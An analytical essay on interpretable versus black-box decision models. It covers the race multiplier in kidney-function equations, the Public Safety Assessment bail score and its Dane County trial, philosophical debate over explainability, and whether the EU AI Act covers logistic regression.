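Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. They calculate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. For anyone whose creatinine is above a baseline κ, a widely used equation from 2009 was

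eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / κ)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black),

where κ is 0.7 milligrams per decilitre for women and 0.9 for men. The equation that replaced it in 2021 has the same form with slightly different numbers and no term for race. The table applies both to a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6.

| Equation | If recorded as Black | If not |
|---|---|---|
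| 2009 | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Under the 2009 equation, this man would have qualified at once unless his record listed him as Black. In that case, his eGFR without the multiplier would have had to fall to 17.3 first. If his eGFR was falling by three units a year, he would have lost about eleven months of waiting time.

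Medical journals had published both this multiplier and the one in an older equation, from 1999, which was about 1.2. The multiplier stayed in use partly because it had a statistical justification. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. Including race therefore made the equation fit better, which was its developers' goal. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, researchers later questioned the evidence for the multiplier, including the idea that differences in muscle mass explained it.

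The harm came from combining the equation with fixed thresholds for referral and transplants. A doctor could see the 1.159 in the formula but not the patients it kept off the waiting list. Those patients had the strongest reason to object, but probably few saw the calculation. Even a doctor who objected could not easily act alone, because laboratories, clinics and transplant centres all used the same numbers.

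In 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force on the subject, and the new equation followed in September 2021. It still produced errors for both groups. When its developers compared the equations with direct measurements, the 2009 version overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in other patients. The 2021 version underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. An underestimate gets a patient onto the waiting list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that weak kidneys cannot clear.

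In June 2022 the network that runs US transplants required centres to use race-neutral equations for new registrations. Centres also had to restore lost waiting time to Black candidates already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up at one centre in April 2024. Of 274 eligible patients, 109 got time back, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died.

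The remaining 104 patients got nothing because the centre did not have the laboratory results it needed. Redoing the calculation takes a minute, but it requires a creatinine level from the right year. Here, patients' ability to contest their scores depended more on old records than on the formula. The figures also leave out the effect on other candidates, who move down the list for scarce kidneys when a rule moves some people up.

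### The Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score meant to help with this decision, predicts whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. Its nine factors are age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about past convictions, sentences and missed court dates (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2020). The PSA does not use race or sex.

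The weights in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) are public. When scored for the risk of a new arrest, a 21-year-old defendant might get 2 points for age, 3 for another pending charge, 1 for an earlier conviction for a minor offence and 1 for missing one court date in the past two years. The total of 7 points converts to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If the court had recorded the missed date by mistake, the defence lawyer could show that the total should be 6 points, or 4 on the scale.

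One of the PSA's developers told Stanford Law School (2019) that the points are rounded odds ratios from a logistic regression. Because the score adds these ratios instead of multiplying them, the PSA only roughly approximates the fitted model. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the three predictions with local policy and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature without payment.

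#### The trial in Dane County

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered the cases in sequence. If a case's number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and if it was odd, the judge decided without the printout.

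The table covers the 1,891 people in the first year's data. The figures on agreement come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the figures on new crimes come from Imai and colleagues.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
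| Judge agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% |
| New criminal activity | 28% | 27% |

The printout hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, but it somewhat changed who had to pay. Imai and colleagues found signs that judges became more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-scoring men, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

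The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Of the people with a score of 5 for new crimes, for example, judges released 45% on a signature when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. But the share of people who went on to commit new crimes did not differ significantly (28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The county had expanded use of the PSA before these results were published. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that judges would get it in all eligible custody cases from 3 January 2020.

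Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court dates only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it would deter only about 5% of people from misconduct and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

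The second explanation implies that even an excellent score could have improved outcomes only slightly. If a score changes the bail decision for one person in ten, and 5% of those people respond to bail, it affects the behaviour of one person in 200. With about 950 people in each group, as in the first year, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the trial could not have detected an effect of half a percentage point. Replacing the PSA with a more accurate black box would not have helped.

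#### Did the judges make fewer mistakes?

A judge can make a better decision without changing what the person does, for example by not demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well anyway. Unnecessary demands for bail are hard to count because nobody knows how a person who had to pay would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by using the random assignment, which makes the two groups alike, so about the same share of each would have behaved well after release on a signature. If judges with the PSA release more of these people on a signature, they must be demanding unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer.

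In the first-year data, 52.4% of people whose judges did not have the PSA were released on a signature and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% of people whose judges had it. That means unnecessary demands for bail were 0.7 points lower with the PSA. The share of people who were released on a signature and did commit a new crime was also lower, at 21.3% with the PSA and 22.4% without it. Together, these results suggest an error rate 1.7 points lower with the PSA, but the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In the version of their study published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and also found no significant improvement.

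They also found that a court that always followed the PSA would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary demand counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. How often the framework recommends cash bail is partly a matter of policy, because a county can change the level of risk that triggers the recommendation without changing the nine factors.

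Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. This is a weak test of black boxes, since nobody had trained the model to predict reoffending from court records.

The trial may have hidden part of the PSA's effect because the same judges saw the score in some cases and not in others. They could have learned from the printouts which factors matter and applied them even in cases without the score, which is easier with a readable score than with a black box. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen and cite evidence consistent with that assumption. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how an experiment's design can change the effect it measures.

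### How judges depart from a score

Judges' decisions in Dane County differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing it made judges better at choosing when to disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

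That result and the finding that the PSA alone did worse than the judge in Dane County can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so they measured who ranked defendants by risk more accurately. The Dane County study compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's own recommendations, which were stricter. A score could rank people well and still recommend bail too often.

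The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They made similar use of the facts it had, but better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. This supports Rudin's argument that judges should know what a score leaves out so they can allow for it, but it also suggests that most judges who try will make things worse.

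Judges may respond less to the score than to the advice that comes with it. Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk predictions in June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk. Albright (2025) estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation by itself made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. A black-box model that gave the same advice might have had the same effect.

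The effect may differ by race. In an earlier presentation of this work, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society found that reforms built around risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the scores.

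### What each kind of evidence can show

The pneumonia study is a case report. It shows that reading a model can expose a serious error, but not how often that happens or how many errors readers miss. Caruana and colleagues did not try the edited model on patients, so nobody knows how many lives the correction would have saved.

The old and new kidney equations are both public, so anyone can work out exactly how the policy change affects a given patient's eligibility. Its effects on health are much harder to isolate, because doctors, patients and transplant centres were changing in other ways too. The same difficulty arose in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants after its reforms with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county had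 adopted the assessment along with other policies, and had previously used a different risk score.

Only the Dane County trial could separate the effect of a score from other influences. But it compared a readable score with no score, so it does not show whether judges would have used a black box better or worse. Finding out would take a head-to-head trial of the kind described earlier, with the same form of recommendation attached to both models.

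### Whether testing the outputs would have been enough

Researchers could have found the asthma error in a neural network without understanding how it worked internally. They could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. Testing all 46 inputs this way would not take much work, and journalists did something similar with Rotterdam's welfare model. Someone with medical knowledge would still have had to recognise that the result was wrong.

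The test can miss effects that differ between patients. In a neural network, asthma might lower the predicted risk for older patients and raise it for younger ones, and an average would hide this. Finding such effects would mean checking 1,035 pairs of inputs, as well as more complicated combinations. The additive model had only 56 terms, so a doctor could inspect them all and correct one without changing the rest. This is the strongest of the three cases for readability.

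Testing the kidney equation would have worked just as well as reading it, because anyone who switched the patient's race would have seen the result change by 15.9% every time. Reading the PSA's formula could not reveal its weakness in Dane County. Researchers found the weakness by comparing scores with what people went on to do, and they could have done the same with a black box.

*Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) describes how Obermeyer and colleagues used large, detailed data sets to show that a proprietary algorithm applied to millions of Americans was biased against Black patients. Yoon and colleagues argue that this would have been much easier if Obermeyer's team had been able to see the algorithm's reasoning.

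That is only partly convincing. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The weights alone would not have revealed this, but a note stating the target would have given doctors good reason to suspect it. The pneumonia model had a similar fault. Its records showed who died after treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it.

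## Philosophical arguments about whether the form of a model matters

Researchers who read the pneumonia model found an error that could have killed patients. Doctors could also read the kidney equation, but its race multiplier stayed in place for two decades. Readability evidently helps more in some cases than in others. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what readability contributes and whether something else could provide the same benefit.

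### The argument from means and ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that black boxes are a problem in themselves. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretability often want something else, such as a decision that is justified or does not discriminate. Interpretability is one possible way to get it, so anyone who describes the problem as a lack of interpretability has already picked a solution and may overlook better ones. Krishnan would rather state the goal and pursue it directly. Krishnan also thinks "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Räz largely answers this objection with an account of linear, tree and additive models.

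Together with what happened to the welfare scores, this suggests a general argument about simple models:

1. People value an interpretable model as a means to ends such as fairness, safety, accountability and contestability.
2. Whether a decision serves those ends also depends on the target, the data, the threshold, the institution that acts on the output, and the chance to appeal.
3. A simple form is therefore not sufficient for those ends.
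4. Institutions can sometimes achieve the same ends by other means, such as clinical trials or audits of outcomes.
5. Where they can, a simple form is not necessary either.

The argument proves less than it may seem to. A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but it is still foolish to drive without one. Similarly, a lender could accept all five statements and still have good reason to use a points score, depending on how much the simple form contributes, whether alternatives are available, and how well they work.

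### A rule can be readable and still lack a reason

There is a strong case that a simple form is not sufficient. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate several complaints that people often treat as one. An institution may keep a model secret, or people may need special training to understand it. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow it even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if they can follow it but the statistical pattern it relies on makes no sense to them. A simple form removes inscrutability but not secrecy, and the model may still be nonintuitive.

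Suppose a lender finds that people who complete its online form in under four minutes default more often, so it adds a point to their risk score. A refused applicant can see the extra point, redo the sum and confirm that they took three minutes. But they still don't know why speed should count against them, and the lender may not know either. People in financial trouble may be in a hurry, or brokers may fill in forms quickly for clients who speak little English, in which case speed may be a proxy for national origin.

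According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually bridge this gap with intuition. For example, most people can see why a lender would consider missed payments and why it should not consider star signs. But much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is little help in judging a pattern that is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. CNAF did something like this when it kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments.

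Black boxes can be documented too, so documentation is also one of the alternatives to a simple form. But the two work well together. Someone who reads the points score will notice the four-minute item and ask about it. In an ensemble with 300 inputs, a reader could easily miss the same item, and even one who found it on the list of inputs would not know how much it counted.

Krishnan makes a related point about neural networks. As Pedeferri explains in a summary also called *Against Interpretability* (2021), tracing how an input travels through a network does not justify the output. It is like answering "why do you think so?" by describing one's neurons. The comparison works less well for a points score, where each step is a fact that a lender could mention to an applicant. But "your debt payments exceed 40% of your income" justifies a refusal only if the lender can defend the 40% limit.

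### What it takes to contest a decision

Contestability seems the goal most likely to require a readable model, because people can hardly challenge what they cannot understand. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine what a successful challenge requires. They distinguish contestation from recourse, in which a loan applicant accepts that the refusal was right and asks what to change. An applicant who contests a refusal claims that the lender is wrong about them as they are now.

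A lender can be wrong in two ways by its own standards. It wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake, though usually nobody can prove it at the time. It also sets a limit on the risk it will accept. If that limit is a 25% risk of default and the true risk for people with a certain file is 20%, refusing an applicant with that file breaks the lender's own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues base contestability on these standards because most disputes never reach a court. An applicant who can show that the lender broke its rule has a good chance of persuading it.

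They then prove that common post hoc explanations cannot show this. One method, LIME, fits a small linear model to a black box's outputs for cases close to the applicant's. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That seems absurd, and if it is, the black box must be wrong about someone with a similar file, but it could still be right about this applicant. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so an error on a similar file gives the lender no reason to reverse this decision. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. They can show that a very similar person would have got the loan, but not which of the two decisions is mistaken.

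Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, the simplest of which is an error in the applicant's file. An applicant who proves that an entry is wrong, and that the correct entry would have led to a loan, has a very strong case, because the lender could resist only by doubting its own model. The applicant can work out the corrected result alone if the model is a points score, but if it is a black box, the lender has to let them rerun it with corrected entries, as the researchers recommend. A simple model therefore makes this kind of challenge easier but isn't necessary for it.

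Another kind is relevant evidence that the model leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The researchers prove that decisions based on more evidence should produce no more mistakes on average, provided that the models estimate risk correctly. If the threshold is 50%, this applies to the number of mistakes. At other thresholds, it applies to a weighted total, with the threshold determining how much each kind of mistake counts. A readable model helps the applicant see that it leaves out future income, although a list of inputs would do that too. The applicant then has to explain why the contract lowers the risk, and someone at the lender must have the authority to take the explanation into account.

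The last kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender fits 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in fitting, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would lend. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to disclose such figures. A lender could reply that most of the models support its decision, so the disagreement seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically. Reading a points score doesn't help here, because it doesn't show what other models would have decided.

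Their proofs cover only post hoc explanations, but the three kinds of evidence are also a useful test for inherently interpretable models. A readable model helps with two of them, though in both cases the applicant still needs an institution that will accept the evidence. The researchers also assume that the institution and the person both want a correct decision, while acknowledging that many real disputes are more adversarial. They set aside challenges to the standards themselves, such as the French organisations' objection to using family circumstances to decide whom to investigate.

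### Whether other means can do the work

The case against requiring models to have a simple form is most developed in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have always relied on treatments they do not understand. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still unexplained. The treatment's effectiveness matters most to the patient. A less accurate model means more missed diagnoses, so London calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something in return.

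London also thinks other methods can achieve much of what people want from interpretability. For example, checking that a model stays accurate on data from many different places may be a better way to make it safe than interpreting it. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues similarly want regulators of diagnostic devices to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the output. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but trust the drugs because a regulator approved them and other experts keep scrutinising them.

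The comparison with drugs is good, but it has a weakness. The pneumonia model was accurate on new patients and still dangerous. London's answer is to validate a model for the exact decision it will inform. For the pneumonia model, that means finding out what happens to asthmatic patients when a hospital sends them home. A clinical trial could have shown this, but only by putting some of those patients in danger. Researchers found the problem by reading the model, which put no patients at risk.

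Even where a trial could replace reading the formula, it may find a mistake later and cost more. Audits can expose unfairness without a readable formula, contrary to Rudin's claim, but only if the agency has data on who belongs to which group and what happened to them. The possibility of a trial or an audit makes little difference if nobody carries one out. DUO, for example, never evaluated its score for student grants.

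Post hoc explanations are another possible substitute. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that they only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still help clinicians understand how it behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions to others. This is compatible with the proofs about contesting loans, because a refused applicant needs proof about their own case, while a doctor deciding when to be suspicious of a model can use a hint that something nearby is wrong.

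In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models matters when it threatens either the model's ability to work beyond the setting where researchers developed it or clinicians' ability to make good decisions with it. Two strategies for addressing these threats are to rely on the model's track record and to build it to be interpretable. A long record in many hospitals is good evidence that a model will work in the next one, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians will make good decisions with it unless the record includes what they did with its output.

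### Rules people can know in advance

Trials and audits protect patients and borrowers as a group, but they do not show individual borrowers how to qualify for a loan. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that a useful explanation should help people plan, give the actual reasons for a decision, and help them judge whether blame or resentment is appropriate. Post hoc explanations often fail at all three because there may be several for the same decision, they may not match what the model did, and they are produced after the decision. Interpretable models can do better. Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen think that these models are sometimes less accurate, and that lawmakers should openly acknowledge this tradeoff.

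The points score from the loan example shows the value for planning. Anyone with 4 points or more is refused, and the applicant had 5. That person can list every change that would be enough on its own: reducing debt payments to 40% of income, saving more than three months' income, or waiting until the missed payment is a year old. Completing two years in the same job would lower the total only to 4, which still means refusal. Someone planning to apply next year can do the same calculation now. A counterfactual explanation might mention only one of these options, and the applicant would receive it only after being refused.

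Applicants who know the rules can also meet them more easily without becoming more likely to repay, for example by borrowing from a relative so that their savings look high on the day they apply. A lender that publishes its scoring rules may have to change them more often, which makes them less useful for planning.

A model's simple form only partly helps people judge whether to blame a lender. A points score shows exactly which facts counted against someone, but whether they should resent the lender depends on why it chose those facts. Finding that out requires the kind of documentation that Selbst and Barocas want.

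Babic and colleagues would accept black boxes for diagnosis but not for allocating scarce resources. Their example is a hospital that uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model there from the outset, with procedures and reasons fixed in advance, even if it were less accurate, because they regard the lost accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

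If they are right, the first premise of the argument from means and ends is incomplete. Deciding by rules people could have known beforehand may be part of what makes an allocation fair, not just a way to produce fair results. An audit cannot replace that. Publishing a neural network's weights would not replace it either, because nobody could use the weights to work out where they stood.

However, the dialysis example combines two tasks, measuring kidney damage and deciding who gets a machine. The hospital could announce a simple rule, such as treating the patients with the worst damage first, and use a black box to measure the damage. Patients already accept laboratory tests that they could not carry out or check themselves. But with a black box, the rule would depend on a measurement that patients cannot challenge, and the kidney equation shows that a measurement can disadvantage a group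 even when the rule that uses it looks neutral. A black box seems acceptable for the measurement only if patients who doubt the result can get an independent one.

### Better decisions from a less accurate model

Hatherley and colleagues answer London by appealing to the same concern, the health of patients. They argue that an accurate output helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, is more common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Doctors also want different things from these systems. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some participants wanted the system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas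 of an image for a pathologist to judge.

They add that if enough doctors prefer interpretable systems, developers have a reason to build them, even if the preference is only a prejudice. This is sound practical advice, but it would also justify anything else doctors like, including a misleading explanation attached to a black box. Their better argument is that doctors may be right to prefer a readable model, because a doctor and a readable model can perform better together. *Disciplining Deliberation*, by the philosopher Sina Fazelpour, develops the same idea for expert decisions in general. A group's performance depends on whether its members make different mistakes and can combine what they know, so experts do not always decide best with the most accurate model.

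In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to know which of 1,000 patients need an urgent scan, and a doctor makes the final decision. The black-box model uses 300 inputs. The readable model uses six, which don't include the patient's medication, even though medication can mask a key symptom.

| Per 1,000 patients | With the black box | With the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 880 |
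| Correct outputs the doctor overrules | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs the doctor corrects | 20 | 60 |
| Final decisions that are right | 900 | 920 |

The readable model makes 20 more mistakes, but the doctor can see that it ignores medication and knows when to adjust for that. The doctor cannot tell whether the black box already accounts for medication. Adjusting its output might count medication twice, so the doctor mostly leaves the output alone.

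For the readable model to produce better decisions, the following must be true, with everything counted in patients:

extra wrong outputs corrected − extra correct outputs overruled > correct outputs lost by using the simpler model.

Here the inequality is 40 − 0 > 20. The doctor must correct more than a third of the readable model's mistakes (40 of 120), compared with a fifth of the black box's. To do so, the doctor must know something relevant that the model leaves out and recognise the patients for whom it matters. The doctor must also not overrule many more correct outputs after seeing the formula, since 20 more would cancel the benefit. The mistakes must be about equally serious. If the readable model's 20 additional errors include most of the deaths, comparing the totals in the table would be misleading. Finally, the hospital must have no easier way to get the same benefit, such as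 telling the doctor whether the black box uses medication.

It is uncertain whether real experts meet these conditions. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they overruled an algorithm, though the best tenth used facts the algorithm lacked and improved on its decisions. In the flat-pricing experiments, seeing the model's formula sometimes made people worse at correcting the model. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, mention the possibility that an expert with a readable model could outperform a more powerful black box, but they doubt that the evidence supports it yet. They are equally cautious about the experiments that found no benefit.

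London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues less than the language on both sides suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy without assurance that patients will benefit. Hatherley and colleagues object only to giving accuracy automatic priority, and do not want to ban black boxes. A trial that compared patients' health under black-box and interpretable models would settle most of their disagreement.

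The comparison can also change over time. Fazelpour describes research on updates that make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in cases where its users had come to rely on it. Suppose a black box makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, mostly among people over 80, and doctors have learned to check those patients and correct 60 of the errors. An update reduces the errors to 80 but spreads them across all ages, and doctors now catch only 10. Uncorrected errors rise from 40 to 70. Developers can avoid this by releasing only updated models that behave roughly as users expect, though this may mean a smaller gain in accuracy. Doctors who inspect a readable model can see what an update has changed.

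### Is the tradeoff a choice between values?

Many philosophers treat the choice between accuracy and interpretability as a moral one. Any model will make mistakes, and deciding which mistakes to risk requires judging how bad they are. Grote and Buchholz think that people sometimes appeal to moral values too soon. In their view, a tradeoff is genuine only if it is impossible to satisfy both aims at once and the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect. If either condition fails, considerations of knowledge and evidence can settle the matter.

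There is no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability when an interpretable model is as accurate as any other. Grote and Buchholz use Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS as their example. The example is imperfect because COMPAS is a poor black box, and a better one might be more accurate than Rudin's model. On the benchmarks, additive models came close to boosted ensembles on many tabular datasets but fell further behind the newest foundation models, so the choice is harder to avoid in this way than when Rudin first proposed it.

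For images, they suggest networks with medical knowledge built in, such as a prototype network that classifies breast lesions in mammograms. They admit that this changes the meaning of "interpretable", because the network is no longer simple, though its comparisons resemble those a radiologist would make. Another possibility is to start with a complex model, learn over time which parts matter, and then build a simpler one that is nearly as accurate. They note that nobody has yet done this with AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

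AlphaFold is also their example of an easy choice. Its purpose is to predict protein structures that scientists can then check by experiment. Nobody is close to fully understanding how proteins fold, so for now accuracy clearly matters more than understanding.

This seems right for AlphaFold, but similar cases are hard to find among decisions about people. A wrong protein structure wastes some laboratory time, whereas a person wrongly refused bail may spend weeks in jail, and no later experiment will show that they would have returned to court. Anyone who says that accuracy clearly matters more in a bail decision is already taking a side in the dispute that the two conditions were supposed to resolve. Someone also has to decide what the model is for, and a lender, a regulator and a refused applicant may disagree, so the choice of purpose involves moral values before anyone compares the models.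 Where both aims can be met at once, there is no need to argue about which matters more, which is a good reason to measure the accuracy gap before debating it.

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour argues that even a real conflict between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values that people associate with them. London disagrees with Babic and colleagues about when accuracy should come first, but both sides assume that a more accurate model means more accurate decisions and that a more interpretable one serves values such as fairness or trust. Neither assumption always holds. A model may accurately predict the wrong target, as when a health system predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it. And in one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in a model's predictions when they saw that the predictions came from a simple decision tree.

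Fazelpour persuasively warns against drawing moral conclusions from a graph of accuracy against interpretability. His argument does not favour simple models in particular. If a less accurate model can lead to better decisions, it can also lead to worse ones, and an institution could excuse almost any weak model by promising that its staff will compensate for its weaknesses. Fazelpour therefore wants institutions to document how experts work with models, as well as how the models performed in testing. He points out that existing forms of documentation mostly leave out how experts work with models.

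He also points out a drawback of precise rules that their advocates tend to overlook. Members of an admissions committee may disagree about what makes a good applicant and still work together, because a vague standard leaves each of them some room for judgement. But before they can use any model, they have to agree on exactly what it should predict. A points score lets everyone, including the members who lost that argument, see the result.

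## How law treats the form of a model

Legislators can attach duties to the kind of model an institution uses or to the decision it makes about someone. Discrimination law mostly attaches them to the decision. A Dutch court annulled the withdrawal of a student's grant because a discriminatory profile had led to the investigation, regardless of how simple the profile was. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems, so an agency that uses a simple enough score may have no duties under it. Data protection law and US credit law require explanations of certain decisions, whatever model is used.

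### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system can, but need not, keep learning after launch. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, adds that inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), an earlier text listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, but the final definition is technology-neutral.

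It matters a great deal whether logistic regression counts as an AI system under the EU's definition. Finance firms pointed out in the EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that lenders build most credit scores with logistic regression, decision trees or similar methods. Bertuzzi reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that the European Commission's departments disagreed about whether logistic regression counts, which delayed the official guidance.

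The European Commission published that guidance, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in draft in February and formally in July. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Optimisation means searching for the numbers that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, as in fitting a regression.

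Read literally, the sentence gives regression as an example of what the excluded system speeds up. This reading would exclude from the Act a program that helps a bank fit its regression faster, but leave open the status of the regression the bank then uses to refuse loans. The Commission's examples fit this narrow reading. One approximates cloud physics for weather forecasts and the other allocates satellite bandwidth, so neither makes decisions about people. But the next sentence adds that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. That is easier to read as a comment on regression itself.

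The broad reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as following fixed, human-programmed rules, with no learning at any stage of the system's life. But CNAF, the French benefits fund, fitted its logistic regressions to files with known outcomes, which is learning from labelled examples. The European Commission lists this among the standard AI techniques.

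Paragraph 49 excludes simple prediction systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are forecasts that only repeat an average, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. A regression with 17 variables does much more than that. Read literally, though, the test depends on a system's performance, not its form. A regression with two inputs predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, so this wording might put COMPAS outside the Act too. The stronger the evidence for Rudin's accuracy claim, the more black boxes the wording would exempt. A court would probably avoid that result by keeping to the examples.

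### The objection from civil liberties campaigners

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the February draft in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), and the July version still contains the wording ICCL criticised. ICCL argues that paragraph 42 excludes regression only when it is used to aid optimisation. Paragraph 45 contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". Using logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits involves the second kind, so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it.

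This argument relies on too broad a reading of paragraph 45, which is about systems that adjust themselves automatically, while many deployed scores have fixed weights. ICCL's other argument is stronger. Under recital 12, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, and a fitted regression involves at least learning and modelling. ICCL also reasonably objects that how long people have used a method is irrelevant to whether it infers.

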